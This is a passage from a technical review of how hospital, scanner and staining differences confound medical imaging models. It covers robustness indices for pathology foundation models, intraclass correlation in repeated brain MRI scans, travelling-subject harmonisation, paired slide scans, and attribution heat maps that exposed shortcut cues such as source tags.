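| Same class and hospital | Same class only | Same hospital only | Neither | 2025 index | PathoROB index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 20 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| 25 | 5 | 15 | 5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 30 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0.75 | 0 |

For the same set of neighbours, the 2025 index is above 1 exactly when PathoROB's is above 0.5, so a score between 0.5 and 1 has opposite meanings on the two scales. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74 on the 2025 scale, which means that hospital matches outnumbered cancer matches. Grisi and colleagues report 0.741 for the same model on PathoROB's oesophageal tissue, which means that biological matches were in the majority. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), citing an earlier version of the PathoROB study, gives a range of 0.463 to 0.877 for the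 20 models. On the 2025 scale, all of these scores would mean that hospital matches outnumbered cancer matches.

The index also varies with the tissue. On Camelyon, PathoROB's collection of lymph node patches from two Dutch hospitals, Phikon-v2 scored 0.019, compared with 0.806 for Virchow2. DINOv2, which was trained on ordinary photographs, scored 0.561 there and beat 12 of the 20 pathology models in Grisi and colleagues' tests. So specialised training does not necessarily make a model encode biology more strongly than the hospital.

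A model with a low index can still represent the disease well. On Camelyon, a nearest-neighbour classifier distinguished tumour from normal tissue with 97.1% accuracy using either CONCH or Hibou-L, although their indices were 0.662 and 0.013. In Hibou-L, patches appear to separate first by hospital and then by tissue, so most of a patch's closest neighbours share its hospital and tissue type. This does little harm to accuracy as long as the reference collection contains both tumour and normal tissue from each hospital.

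### Patches the index leaves out

The same pattern creates a problem for PathoROB's index. If all of a patch's nearest neighbours share its class and hospital, the patch contributes nothing to the score. Grisi and colleagues found that only 10% to 46% of Camelyon patches contributed, depending on the model, so different models are scored on different patches.

The number of patches that contribute to a PathoROB score depends on k, the number of nearest neighbours examined for each patch. PathoROB uses the k that works best for classifying tissue. On Camelyon, k was 11, but the nearest neighbour that differed from a patch in exactly one respect typically ranked about 149th, so most patches contributed nothing. On the other two collections, k was 61 and 71, and most patches contributed. *Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping* (2025)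 used 25 neighbours. Scores are comparable only when the dataset, formula and k are the same.

Grisi and colleagues propose a measure that covers every patch, the Cross-confounder Robustness Margin (CRoMa). For each patch they find the five nearest neighbours of the SO kind and the five nearest of the OS kind, however far away they are, and compare the average distances:

margin = (distance to OS − distance to SO) / (distance to OS + distance to SO)

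If a patch's average distance is 0.3 to different tissue from the same hospital and 0.2 to tissue of the same class from another hospital, the margin is (0.3 − 0.2)/(0.3 + 0.2) = 0.2. A positive margin means that the tissue of the same class is closer. On Camelyon, the median margin ranged from −0.44 for Hibou-L to 0.20 for Virchow2 and CONCH. Even with Virchow2, 12.9% of patches had a margin of zero or below, which the single index does not show.

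The margin adds little as a way of ranking the models. On Camelyon, it ranked them in nearly the same order as PathoROB's index (a rank correlation of 0.95, where 1 means identical order), and both closely followed the accuracy of a simple nearest-neighbour probe that predicts the hospital. The margin is useful because it identifies the particular patches where the hospital affects the representation more than the tissue does.

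### From encoding to diagnostic errors

PathoROB also tests whether classifiers learn to use the hospital as a shortcut, with a design that resembles Zech and colleagues' engineered cohorts. Grisi and colleagues repeated the test by training linear classifiers to recognise tissue from frozen embeddings while strengthening the association between tissue and hospital in the training set. On Camelyon, the tumour and normal patches at first came equally from both hospitals. By the end, one hospital supplied all the tumour patches and the other all the normal ones. The number of patches per hospital and per class stayed constant.

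The test patches remained balanced, so a classifier that relied on the hospital would lose accuracy. In Zech and colleagues' internal tests, by contrast, relying on the hospital improved accuracy. Among the 20 models, those with higher PathoROB indices lost less of their accuracy above chance, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.92 on the three collections. The correlations were lower, at 0.65 to 0.84, on patches from other hospitals, where unfamiliar slides can also cause errors.

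This is good evidence that neighbour statistics predict how readily a classifier will learn a hospital shortcut when the training data contain one. It does not show that any particular diagnostic system has learned one. The loss of above-chance accuracy also varied considerably between models. Among four that produce one embedding for an entire prostate slide, the average loss ranged from 6.5% to 24.5%.

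BIFOLD describes one such error, in which a classifier confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because it had associated the patch's hospital with healthy tissue. Kömen and colleagues also tested predictions for whole slides, searches for similar cases, and the automatic grouping of patches. They conclude that weakly robust models can cause major diagnostic errors. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports that further training raised the index by between 0.048 and 0.366.

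### Robustness to altered images

Robustness can also mean that a classifier keeps working when someone alters the image. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026) tested twelve pathology foundation models for this kind of robustness. They trained a linear classifier on each model's embeddings for four tasks, then applied eleven kinds of alteration to the test images, including noise, compression, blur, rotation and stain changes. For each kind, they searched for the most damaging version within a set limit, raised the limit step by step, and averaged the AUC over all the steps.

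Noise, brightness changes and compression were the most damaging, with average AUCs of roughly 0.4 to 0.6. Stain changes gave AUCs of 0.6 to 0.75, and blur, rotation, cropping and zooming gave 0.8 to 1.0. Phikon-v2 was consistently among the best models, although it had the lowest robustness index of the ten that de Jong and colleagues tested.

The two results are compatible. Yajnik and colleagues measured the output of a trained classifier, which can give little weight to the parts of an embedding that distinguish hospitals, whereas the index treats every part alike. Artificial noise may also have little in common with the differences between two laboratories. Neither result can substitute for the other, and a claim that a model is "robust" is incomplete unless it specifies the kind of change the model is robust to.

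Yajnik and colleagues also tested the classifiers on groups of images whose embeddings were unlike those in the training set. The average AUC fell by 0.02 on one collection and by 0.23 on another. In the tests with altered images, the gains from larger models levelled off beyond about 300 to 600 million parameters. Adding training data may matter more than adding parameters. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* cites a correlation of 0.692 between the amount of training data and PathoROB's robustness scores.

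### Correcting for chance

Neighbours can match by accident, and they do so more often when a dataset has few classes or few hospitals. Suppose a dataset has y equally common classes and d equally common hospitals, unrelated to each other. A random neighbour shares the class with probability 1/y and the hospital with probability 1/d, so the 2025 index of an embedding that contains no information at all is

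(1/y) / (1/d) = d/y

With two classes and ten hospitals, the chance level is 5, which would look like outstanding robustness. This problem doesn't arise in De Jong and colleagues' data, which have five cancer types and five centres. For PathoROB's index, the same reasoning gives a chance level of (d − 1)/(d + y − 2), where d is the number of centres and y the number of classes. That is 0.5 for Camelyon but 0.29 for the oesophageal collection, which has six tissue classes and three centres. A score of 0.4 would therefore be below chance on Camelyon but above chance on the oesophageal collection.

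Witte, Lennartz and colleagues (2026), in *EXPOSE*, introduced the Domain Robustness Index (DoRI) to correct for this, and used it to check the effect of masking parts of an embedding. They take the share of neighbours with the same label, express its excess over chance as a multiple of chance, and subtract the same quantity for the domain, meaning the scanner or method of preparation. The formula simplifies to

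DoRI = y × (share with the same label) − d × (share with the same domain)

The earlier patch, with 30 label matches and 40 hospital matches among 50 neighbours, has a DoRI of 5 × 0.6 − 5 × 0.8 = −1 if there are five labels and five hospitals. If there are only two hospitals, its DoRI is 5 × 0.6 − 2 × 0.8 = 1.4. The sign changes because 40 hospital matches out of 50 are much less surprising with two hospitals than with five. The 2025 index would be 0.75 in both cases.

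Witte and colleagues state that DoRI lies between −1 and 1, but the second of these results is outside that range. If neither share falls below chance, the limits for y labels and d domains are 1 − d and y − 1, which match the stated range when there are two of each. One of their analyses has two labels (whether or not prostate cancer returned within five years) and six domains, so the score could fall as low as −5. DoRI therefore corrects for the chance level but does not put different datasets on a common scale.

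The correction also assumes that all groups are the same size, but two of the six domains in Witte and colleagues' dataset supply about two thirds of the images. If the neighbours came at random from the whole dataset, at least 25% of them would share a patch's domain, instead of the 17% the formula assumes. This alone would lower DoRI by about 0.5. Researchers could avoid the error by calculating chance from the actual group sizes, or by shuffling the labels many times and averaging the scores.

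### When hospitals differ in their patients

Like the chest X-ray collections, the hospitals differ partly in their patients. Howard and colleagues found that age, ancestry, tumour stage and several molecular features of breast cancer all varied significantly between the sites in TCGA. De Jong and colleagues add that because patient groups differ, the parts of an embedding that represent the hospital probably overlap with those that represent disease.

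PathoROB reduces this problem by balancing the classes. Its Camelyon collection, for example, has 5,100 tumour patches and 5,100 normal patches from each hospital. But two hospitals with equal numbers of tumour patches may still treat different kinds of tumour. If one hospital treats more advanced cancers, its patches may lie close together for a biological reason, and the index will count some of that biology as a hospital signature.

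The choice of biological label also matters. When Grisi and colleagues divided prostate slides into cancer and benign tissue, one of the four whole-slide models had a clearly positive median margin. When they divided another set of slides into six grade groups, the median margin was negative for all four. Neighbouring grades look more alike than cancer and benign tissue do, so a hospital signature of the same strength can more easily outweigh the difference between them. The two sets of slides also differed in other ways, so the finer labels may not explain the entire change.

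All these measures require a label for the source. Grisi and colleagues point out that their margin cannot reveal a confounder that nobody has specified, and that a hospital label combines the effects of staining, scanning and tissue preparation. To separate the scanner's effects from differences between patients, researchers can scan the same slide on several machines.

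## Measuring the same object twice

Two scans of one slide on different machines show the same cells and stain, so any difference between them comes from the scanning. This is a paired measurement, meaning two or more records of the same object made with different apparatus. It is the most direct way to change the apparatus while holding the world fixed. The statistics come from research on test-retest reliability, which compares the variation among repeated measurements of one object with the variation between objects.

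### Splitting the variance

Suppose a feature gives one number for each brain scan. A simple model of that number is

score = overall average + patient effect + scanner effect + error

The patient effect is how far a patient's true level is from the average patient's. The scanner effect is the amount a machine adds to every patient's score. The error covers whatever differs between two scans of one patient on one machine, such as electronic noise or the position of the head. This model has the same form as the one for annotators' labels and the one in *Confidence Intervals and Sample Size for the ICC in Two‐Way ANOVA Models*.

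If the three effects are independent, their variances add up to the total variance of the scores. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, describe the intraclass correlation in general terms as

ICC = variance of interest / (variance of interest + unwanted variance)

The ICC is also the expected correlation between two measurements of the same object. Two scans correlate because of what they have in common, which depends partly on how the study was designed, so the ICC depends on the design too.

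Take a feature with a patient variance of 1, a scanner variance of 4 and an error variance of 0.5, for a total of 5.5. Suppose that many hospitals take part in a study and each rescans its own patients on its own machine. The two scans of a patient then share both the patient effect and the scanner effect:

apparent ICC = (1 + 4) / 5.5 = 0.91

Now suppose that every patient visits every scanner, and we compare scans from different machines. These share only the patient effect:

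ICC = 1 / 5.5 = 0.18

Researchers often regard an ICC above 0.8 or 0.9 as good or excellent, so the first study would report a very reliable feature, even though the feature mostly measures the scanner. A feature can therefore have a high ICC on repeat scans and still mainly track the scanner.

Brandmaier, Wenger and colleagues (2018) present a method for this problem in *Assessing reliability in neuroimaging research through intra-class effect decomposition (ICED)*. In their example, a person has two scans on one day without leaving the machine, and two more on another day with a short break outside it between scans. Each pair shares a day, but only the first pair also shares a position in the scanner. If the first pair correlates more strongly, the extra correlation measures the effect of repositioning. The same reasoning works for sites and scanners, provided the study includes some pairs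 of scans that share each factor and some that don't.

When one machine does both scans for all the patients, the scanner effect is the same for everyone and adds nothing to the variance, so the ICC is 1/1.5 = 0.67. Such a study cannot detect the scanner effect. It can also overstate reliability if the machine affects some patients more than others, for instance by exaggerating the size of large heads. This patient-by-scanner effect repeats on every visit, so it looks like a stable trait of the patient.

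With data from several scanners, researchers can calculate two versions of the ICC. The agreement version counts differences between scanners as error and gives 0.18 in the example. The consistency version ignores any constant amount that a scanner adds to everyone's score, and gives 1/1.5 = 0.67. Liljequist and colleagues recommend reporting both when scanners differ systematically. Consistency is enough for comparing patients measured on the same scanner, but a clinic that applies one threshold to scores from several scanners needs agreement.

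### Brain age on three scanners

*Repeatability and reproducibility of brain age estimates in multiple sclerosis* (Bos, van Nederpelt and colleagues, 2025) describes a learned feature that behaves much like the invented one. Brain-age models estimate a person's age from an MRI scan. Subtracting the person's actual age from this estimate gives a gap that tends to be larger in people with multiple sclerosis and some other brain diseases. Thirty people with multiple sclerosis and ten healthy people were each scanned twice on each of three machines within about four hours, too short a time for their brains to age.

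| Model | ICC, same scanner | ICC, different scanners (consistency) | Smallest detectable change, same scanner | Smallest detectable change, different scanners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| brainageR | 0.99 | above 0.93 | 2.1 years | 6.6 years |
| MIDI | above 0.94 | 0.88 or more | 3.2 years | 5.6 years |
| DeepBrainNet | above 0.98 | 0.61 to 0.97 | 2.4 years | 22.7 years |

The smallest detectable change is the difference between two scans that measurement error alone would rarely produce. Bos and colleagues calculated it from the standard error of measurement (SEM), the typical size of the error in one score:

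smallest detectable change = 1.96 × √2 × SEM

For DeepBrainNet, the SEM was 0.87 years on one machine and 8.17 years across machines. Squaring these figures gives variances of 0.76 and 66.7, so the scanner accounts for about 99% of the error variance across machines. With this model, the average gap between the people with multiple sclerosis and the healthy group was about five years, a difference that a change of scanner could easily hide or create.

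DeepBrainNet gave consistently younger ages on the General Electric machine than on the two Siemens machines. The consistency ICCs between the General Electric machine and the other two were only 0.61 and 0.63. A constant offset would not lower these ICCs, so the General Electric machine must have affected some people's estimates more than others'. The second scan on that machine reproduced those estimates almost exactly, which is why the same-scanner ICC did not reveal the problem. The machine also used a different sequence of radio pulses to form its images, so either the hardware or the sequence could be responsible.

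A model whose estimates are stable under one kind of change may not be stable under others. *Examining the reliability of brain age algorithms* compared scans of people who kept still with scans of the same people moving their heads. DeepBrainNet's ICC was at least 0.94 even with a lot of movement, while brainageR's fell to 0.71. These ICCs are for estimated age, which varies widely because people's real ages do, so they are not directly comparable with those of Bos and colleagues.

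*Longitudinal brain-age predictions comprising long-duration spaceflight missions* reports ICCs of 0.94 to 0.97 for three other models, using scans taken half an hour apart. It concludes that 94% to 97% of the variance reflects true differences between individuals. That does not follow if both scans came from the same scanner, as seems likely, because any stable effect of the scanner would count as a difference between individuals. The paper's thresholds for a genuine change in brain age, 2.2 to 3.8 years, would also hold only if a person is scanned on the same scanner each time.

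### What each design can separate

Studies of repeated measurement differ in which effects they can estimate:

| Design | What it can estimate | What it cannot separate |
|---|---|---|
| All patients scanned twice on one machine | Error | The patient effect from the patient-by-scanner effect |
| Each patient scanned twice on the local machine | Error | The patient effect from the scanner effect |
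| Every patient scanned once on every machine | Patient and scanner effects | The patient-by-scanner effect from error |
| Every patient scanned at least twice on every machine | All of these effects | The individual causes of the scanner effect |
| A phantom scanned repeatedly on every machine | Scanner effect and error for that object | How the scanner affects different patients |

PairCams, with its paired photographs from two cameras, is an example of the design with one record per machine.

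A phantom is a test object whose contents are known. Because researchers know the true value, they can tell which scanner is wrong, whereas scans of patients show only that two scanners disagree. But a phantom may look nothing like the images a network was trained on, so a feature that stays the same across scanners for a plastic cylinder may still vary between them for a brain.

Some researchers therefore use a person as the phantom. *Benchmarking the Reproducibility of Brain MRI Segmentation Across Scanners and Time* (2025) uses 73 scans of one healthy man, taken at several sites over 17 years. His brain aged during that time, so some differences between the scans are real. *Harmonizing MR Images Across 100+ Scanners* (2026) includes another frequently scanned volunteer but leaves out repeat scans from the same machine, so its data can't show how much of the variation between machines is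 ordinary error.

Measurements of a single person cannot yield an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), because there is no variation between people. Researchers instead report the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the repeated measurements divided by their mean. Brandmaier and colleagues show that the ICC can change while the coefficient of variation stays the same. They ran two simulations of ten measurements on each of five people, and each person's repeated measurements varied equally in both. The coefficient of variation was 0.07 both times, but the ICC was 0.48 when the people differed no more than the repeated measurements did, and 0.96 when the standard deviation between people was five times as large.

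A design with travelling volunteers and some repeats avoids most of these problems. *A multi-site, multi-modal travelling-heads resource for brain MRI harmonisation* scanned 20 healthy people on six scanners each, from a pool of eight in Oxford and Nottingham, and scanned nine of them five more times on one of the machines. A summary in the *Proceedings for the Inaugural Meeting of the International Society for Tractography* (2026) reports that differences between people overlapped little with differences between repeats on one machine, but substantially with differences between machines. For many brain measurements, then, a difference between scanners can be mistaken for a difference between people.

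How serious this is depends on the measurement. In *Relationships between Head Circumference, Brain Volume and Cognition in Children*, eight adults had two scans at each of four sites. Their brain volumes varied by 1.5% across scanners and 7.7% between people, and the reported intraclass correlation (ICC) was 0.994. The two percentages imply an ICC of about 0.96 for a single scan, so the published figure may describe an average of several scans. Either value means that most of the variation in measured brain volume came from differences between people rather than scanners.

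Measures of brain activity are less reliable than measures of brain structure. *Reliability of multi-site UK Biobank MRI brain phenotypes* reports an average ICC of 0.67 for six patterns of connection between brain networks across four sites, and 0.75 across only the sites with Siemens machines. The figure for the same patterns in UK Biobank, a large British health study, was 0.89. *Harmonization in Magnetic Resonance Imaging* (2025), a survey of the field, also finds that functional measures vary much more between scanners than structural ones. It adds that datasets of travelling volunteers are expensive and usually small.

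### People who travel between sites

In *Harmonization of resting-state functional MRI data across multiple imaging sites*, Yamashita, Yahata and colleagues (2019) used a small group of travelling participants to separate two kinds of difference between sites. Measurement bias comes from the scanners and their settings, while sampling bias comes from the people each site recruits.

Their main collection covered 805 people at nine Japanese sites, some healthy and some with depression, schizophrenia, autism or obsessive-compulsive disorder. Nine healthy men then travelled to those sites and three others for 411 scanning sessions in total. The researchers divided the brain into 268 regions and calculated how closely activity in each pair of regions rose and fell together, which gave 35,778 connection strengths per scan. In the main collection, about a third of the connections differed significantly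 between sites.

They described each connection with two equations:

patient's connection = average + measurement bias of the site + sampling bias of the site + effect of the disorder + noise

traveller's connection = average + measurement bias of the site + traveller's own effect + noise

The measurement bias appears in both equations. Since the same men visited every site, we can estimate it from their measurements, and fitting the two equations together then lets us estimate the sampling bias. For example, suppose a connection averages 0.08 higher at one site than at another in healthy people, but only 0.05 higher in the travellers. The machines account for 0.05 of the gap, and the remaining 0.03 comes from differences in whom the sites recruited.

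The next table gives the standard deviation of each effect across all the connections, so a larger number means a stronger influence.

| Source of variation | Standard deviation |
|---|---|
| Differences between individual travellers | 0.066 |
| Measurement bias | 0.041 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.038 |
| Depression | 0.033 |
| Autism | 0.030 |
| Sampling bias, healthy people | 0.027 |
| Sampling bias, people with depression or schizophrenia | 0.021 to 0.022 |

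The scanner and its settings thus affected the connections slightly more than any of the three disorders did. The effects of measurement bias and of the disorders were also somewhat similar in pattern. The correlation between one site's measurement bias and the effect of depression reached 0.31, so a classifier that responded to the scanner could be mistaken for one that had found signs of depression. The scanner setting that determines the direction in which each image slice is encoded contributed most to the measurement bias, followed by the manufacturer.

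Yamashita and colleagues also tested whether the sampling bias arose by chance. If every site drew from the same population, sites with more participants should differ less from the average. A model in which each site draws from its own population fit the data better, but the evidence is weak because there were only six sites and the p-value was 0.047.

The equations assume that a scanner changes everyone's connections by the same amount. The travellers were all healthy men aged 24 to 32, whereas the patients with depression were about 43 on average and more than half were women. If a machine affects older or ill people differently, some of its effect will end up in the estimates of sampling bias or of the disorder. All the autistic participants came from one site, so the model also could not separate the effect of autism from that site's sampling bias.

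Studies of newer models often don't include people scanned at more than one site. Tao, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Batch Effects In Brain Foundation Model Embeddings*, trained classifiers on the embeddings of two brain-imaging models. In data from people with and without attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder, the classifiers identified which of nine sites had scanned a person with up to 94% accuracy, but identified the diagnosis with at most 71% accuracy. Adjusting for age and sex made little difference to how the embeddings clustered by site, but each site had scanned different people, who could still differ in other ways. Three batches came from one Beijing site with identical scanners and settings, yet the third still formed the most distinct cluster there, so the scanner model and its settings cannot fully explain the clustering.

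### One slide on several scanners

Tissue slides are easier to transport than people, and they don't age between scans. *SCORPION* (Ryu, Song and colleagues, 2025) scanned 48 slides on five machines, aligned the images, and selected ten regions from each slide. This gave 480 regions and 2,400 patches, one per machine for each region.

Ryu and colleagues first plotted the embeddings from five scanners without matching patches that showed the same tissue. The embeddings overlapped so much that the scanner seemed to make little difference. The researchers then plotted how far each patch deviated from the image of the same tissue on a reference scanner, and the five scanners separated clearly. Differences between tissues had hidden the smaller but regular shift caused by the scanner. An analysis of unpaired images can miss such a shift for the same reason.

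They then tested a network that outlines cancer and the tissue around it. For each of the ten pairs of scanners, they compared the two outlines of the same tissue using the Dice score, which is twice the area of overlap divided by the sum of their areas. A score of 100 means identical outlines. The average was 84.9, and the worst pair of scanners scored 75.6. Because the tissue was the same, these scores measure how much the output depends on the scanner, without needing correct labels for the test images.

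In *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025) scanned 323 lung cancer specimens on six machines, and again on one of them at lower magnification, for 2,261 scans in all. For each of five foundation models, they trained a classifier on the model's embeddings to predict from the image whether the tumour had a mutation in EGFR, a gene that helps determine treatment. They measured disagreement as the coefficient of variation of a classifier's raw scores for the same specimen across the six machines.

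ScanGen, their training method, adds two penalties. One penalises distance between embeddings of the same specimen from different scanners, and the other penalises closeness between different specimens from the same scanner. The results for 224 test specimens were:

| Model | AUC | Variation across scanners | AUC with ScanGen | Variation with ScanGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon | 0.738 | 0.389 | 0.768 | 0.121 |
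| UNI | 0.733 | 0.401 | 0.744 | 0.318 |
| Virchow | 0.744 | 0.443 | 0.758 | 0.206 |
| Gigapath | 0.736 | 0.450 | 0.770 | 0.414 |
| H-Optimus-0 | 0.821 | 0.324 | 0.835 | 0.215 |

UNI's embeddings did not visibly group by scanner in a two-dimensional plot, yet its predictions varied about as much as those of the other models. Such a plot discards most of the embedding, so a lack of clusters is weak evidence that the scanner has no effect.

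The coefficient of variation is an awkward choice for these scores. Brandmaier and colleagues point out that it makes sense only for positive quantities with a true zero, such as volumes. The raw scores in the EGFR study can be negative, and a score of zero means a predicted probability of one half. Suppose two scanners give one specimen scores of 2.0 and 2.2, and another specimen scores of 0.1 and 0.3. Both pairs differ by 0.2, but the coefficient is about 0.05 for the first specimen and 0.5 for the second. The published averages therefore depend heavily on how many specimens had scores near zero.

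A count of changed decisions would be easier to interpret. When two scans of one specimen give opposite answers about the mutation, at least one answer must be wrong. A stable AUC does not rule this out, because a scanner can raise every score by the same amount without changing the order of the patients. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* cites a study of identical slides in which the scanner affected how well predicted probabilities matched outcomes, though the AUC stayed largely stable.

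Whether a scanner shifts every slide's embedding in the same way also matters. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) found that embeddings from different scanners formed similarly shaped clouds in different positions, which suggests a nearly constant offset. Hou and Huang (2026), in *One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models*, tested whether part of the shift is specific to the slide. Their method, SLIDERULER, uses nine regions of a slide to predict the shift in the tenth. It learns the relationship from SCORPION's paired scans, but then needs only one scan of a new slide.

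With two encoders, this correction reduced the distance between an embedding and its counterpart on the reference scanner by 16% to 39%. Hou and Huang then replaced the nine regions with regions from another slide scanned on the same machine, and found that only 6% to 9% of the improvement depended on using the same slide. The scanner's effect therefore seems to be mostly the same across slides, with a small part that varies. That part may not be purely technical, since regions from the same slide also have similar tissue.

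A simpler correction, which applied one learned formula to every slide, brought one encoder's embeddings closer to the reference than SLIDERULER did. But when the scanner was absent from the training data, the simpler correction moved 19.6% of regions noticeably further from the reference, compared with 3.1% for SLIDERULER.

Before any correction, the closest of 80 reference images showed the correct tissue region 93.9% of the time with one encoder and 99.8% with the other. All 80 candidates came from the reference scanner, so no candidate could rank higher because it shared a scanner with the query. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* notes that when some candidates do share the query's scanner, an encoder sensitive to the scanner may rank similar tissue from that scanner above the true match. The same thing happened with cameras in the hard version of PairCams.

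### Changing the stain as well

Rescanning a slide leaves the stain unchanged, so a model that passes these tests may still respond to how a laboratory stains its slides. Researchers vary the stain by cutting neighbouring slices from one block of tissue and staining each differently. The PLISM dataset covers all 91 combinations of 13 staining protocols and seven scanners, using samples of 46 human tissue types.

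*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* tested seven models on PLISM by searching for the same location among 256 candidates. The models correctly matched 75% to 98% of locations when only the scanner changed, and 56% to 83% when the stain changed. Further training on matching pairs raised accuracy to at least 99% for scanner changes and to between 88% and 93% for stain changes. The stain seems to be the greater obstacle, but the differently stained images come from neighbouring slices, which do not contain exactly the same cells, so part of the gap reflects real differences in the tissue.

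In *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, Chai, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on one case of each of 14 soft-tissue tumours (sarcomas and conditions that resemble them). Thirty British hospitals stained a slice from each case in their usual way, and the researchers scanned the slides on three machines. They call the foundation models' robustness encouraging, particularly that of UNI-v2, Virchow and TITAN.

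In plots of the embeddings, both UNI-v2 and TITAN grouped the slides by tumour type, and neither grouped them by hospital. Within each tumour type, UNI-v2 also formed three smaller groups that matched the scanners, while TITAN showed little sign of this. However, each tumour type came from a single patient, so the models may have grouped the slides by patient, and these plots cannot show that they recognise the disease.

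A second experiment avoided this problem by using eight cases of each tumour, all stained at one hospital. The researchers scanned the same slides on three machines, trained a separate classifier on each set of scans, and tested all the classifiers on other slides scanned on one of the machines. UNI-v2 and TITAN did well whichever machine supplied the training scans. Virchow and three other models lost accuracy when the training and test scans came from different machines. So UNI-v2 encoded which scanner was used, but this had little effect on the diagnosis.

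The models were less accurate on ordinary slides stained at 74 institutions. Average accuracy across the 14 diagnoses fell from 93.2% to 86.9% for TITAN, from 93.9% to 84.2% for UNI-v2, and from 82.1% to 46.6% for an older type of network used for comparison. These slides came from different patients, some of whom may have been harder to diagnose. Adding 121 slides from the same source to the training data significantly improved four of the seven models, including UNI-v2. This suggests that unfamiliar staining caused some of the errors, although the extra slides also gave the models more cases to learn from.

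### Agreement without information

Paired images must show the same tissue, which requires careful alignment. If one image is slightly shifted, different cells appear at its edges. The model may then be right to give a different answer, but the analysis will count the difference as an effect of the scanner. In a separate set of prostate biopsies, Hou and Huang's automatic check rejected the alignment for 13 of 35 slides. Leaving out such slides improves the comparison but may remove the ones on which the scanners differ most.

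*UWarp* (2025) aligned scans of 50 breast tissue slides from five scanners and compared a model's predictions patch by patch. The patches with the largest differences tended to contain densely packed cells. The model may be more sensitive to the scanner in dense tissue, or a small misalignment may change the image more there. Shifting one scan by a few pixels and measuring how much the predictions change would help separate the two explanations.

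Even with perfect alignment, a feature that always equals 1 would agree across machines without measuring anything about the object. For example, a network that labels every pixel as background would have a Dice score of 100 between any two machines. Ryu and colleagues encountered a milder form of this problem when they trained their network to produce the same outlines for an image and a recoloured copy. Giving this goal more weight kept improving agreement between scanners, but beyond a certain weight the outlines became less accurate. They attribute the decline to consistent but trivial predictions.

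The ICC gives some protection, because its numerator is zero for a feature that doesn't vary between patients. But any lasting difference between patients raises it, whether or not the difference has anything to do with disease. A supposed tumour feature that actually measures the thickness of the tissue slice could have an ICC close to 1 on every scanner. The ICC also rises if the study recruits more varied patients. With a patient variance of 20 instead of 1, the invented feature would have an ICC of 20/24.5 = 0.82 across scanners, even though the scanners would distort its scores as much as before. For this reason, Bos and colleagues also report the error in years.

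A convincing test therefore measures both agreement between scanners and sensitivity to the differences that matter. Carloni and colleagues did this by reporting the AUC for the mutation alongside the variation across scanners. *Brain-age in ultra-low-field MRI* separately compares estimated ages with people's real ages, with estimates from a conventional scanner, and between two low-field scanners.

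*Large-scale modality-invariant foundation models for brain MRI analysis* (2025) applies the same idea to embeddings. It trains a network to give similar embeddings to different types of MRI scan of the same brain region. The average distance between these embeddings fell from 0.50–0.60 to about 0.007, while the distance between embeddings of different people stayed at about 0.6, so the network had not made all its embeddings alike. But different types of scan are sensitive to different properties of tissue, and some lesions are much clearer in one type than in another. An embedding that is almost the same for every type may have lost that information, and the distance between people would not reveal the loss.

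## Heat maps and edited images

Measuring an object twice requires access to the object and usually to a second machine. Researchers who have only a trained model and some images can instead look for the parts of an image that affect the output, or edit one part and measure how much the output changes.

### Computing a heat map

An attribution map, or heat map, gives each pixel a score for its effect on a model's output. Many methods start from the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as one pixel becomes slightly brighter. Integrated gradients, a common method, adds up the gradients along a path from a baseline image x̄, often all black, to the actual image x. For a class score f, the attribution of pixel i is

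attribution(i) = (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ gᵢ(x̄ + α(x − x̄)) dα

where gᵢ is the gradient of f with respect to pixel i, and α runs from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the image). In practice, a program averages the gradient over a few dozen blends of the two images.

Suppose a pixel adds its brightness to the score, up to a maximum of 1. At a brightness of 3 the gradient is zero, so a map of plain gradients would show the pixel as irrelevant. Along the path from black, the gradient is 1 for the first third and 0 for the rest, so the attribution is 3 × ⅓ = 1, which is what the pixel contributed. The attributions of all the pixels add up to f(x) − f(x̄). But they depend on the baseline. If the baseline is black, a black pixel always gets an attribution of zero, even if the network relies on that pixel being black.

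### The tag on the horse photographs

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, used layer-wise relevance propagation. This method divides the output score among the units of the last layer in proportion to their contributions, then divides each unit's share among the units that feed it, and so on back to the pixels.

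They applied it to two classifiers for PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs in 20 categories. One was a neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises the small patterns in each part of an image. The two recognised horses about equally well, with average precisions of 81.6 and 80.5 out of 100.

The network's maps highlighted the horse and rider. The other classifier's maps highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a tag naming their source. Researchers had used the collection for almost a decade without noticing the tags. When Lapuschkin and colleagues erased the tag from a horse photograph, the classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the classifier's answer changed to "horse". The map suggested where to look, and the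 edits established that the classifier used the tag.

Checking thousands of heat maps by eye is slow, so SpRAy (spectral relevance analysis) sorts them into groups first. It shrinks the maps to the same small size, links each one to the maps most like it, and looks for groups with many links inside and few links between them. A large gap between successive eigenvalues, which are numbers calculated from the pattern of links, indicates how many distinct groups there are. A person then examines a few maps from each group.

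The horse maps formed four groups. One highlighted the horse and rider, one hurdles and other riding scenery, and two the tag, with one group for upright photographs and the other for wide ones. SpRAy also found that the neural network had learned to use the padding around aeroplane photographs. The network needed square images, so the researchers had padded each photograph by repeating its edge pixels, which for aeroplanes were mostly plain blue. Changing the padding strongly affected the output. The researchers had already looked through maps for all 20 categories without noticing that the network used the padding.

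Clustering found both cues because each appeared in similar places in many images. A person still had to recognise the tag or the padding in the highlighted area.

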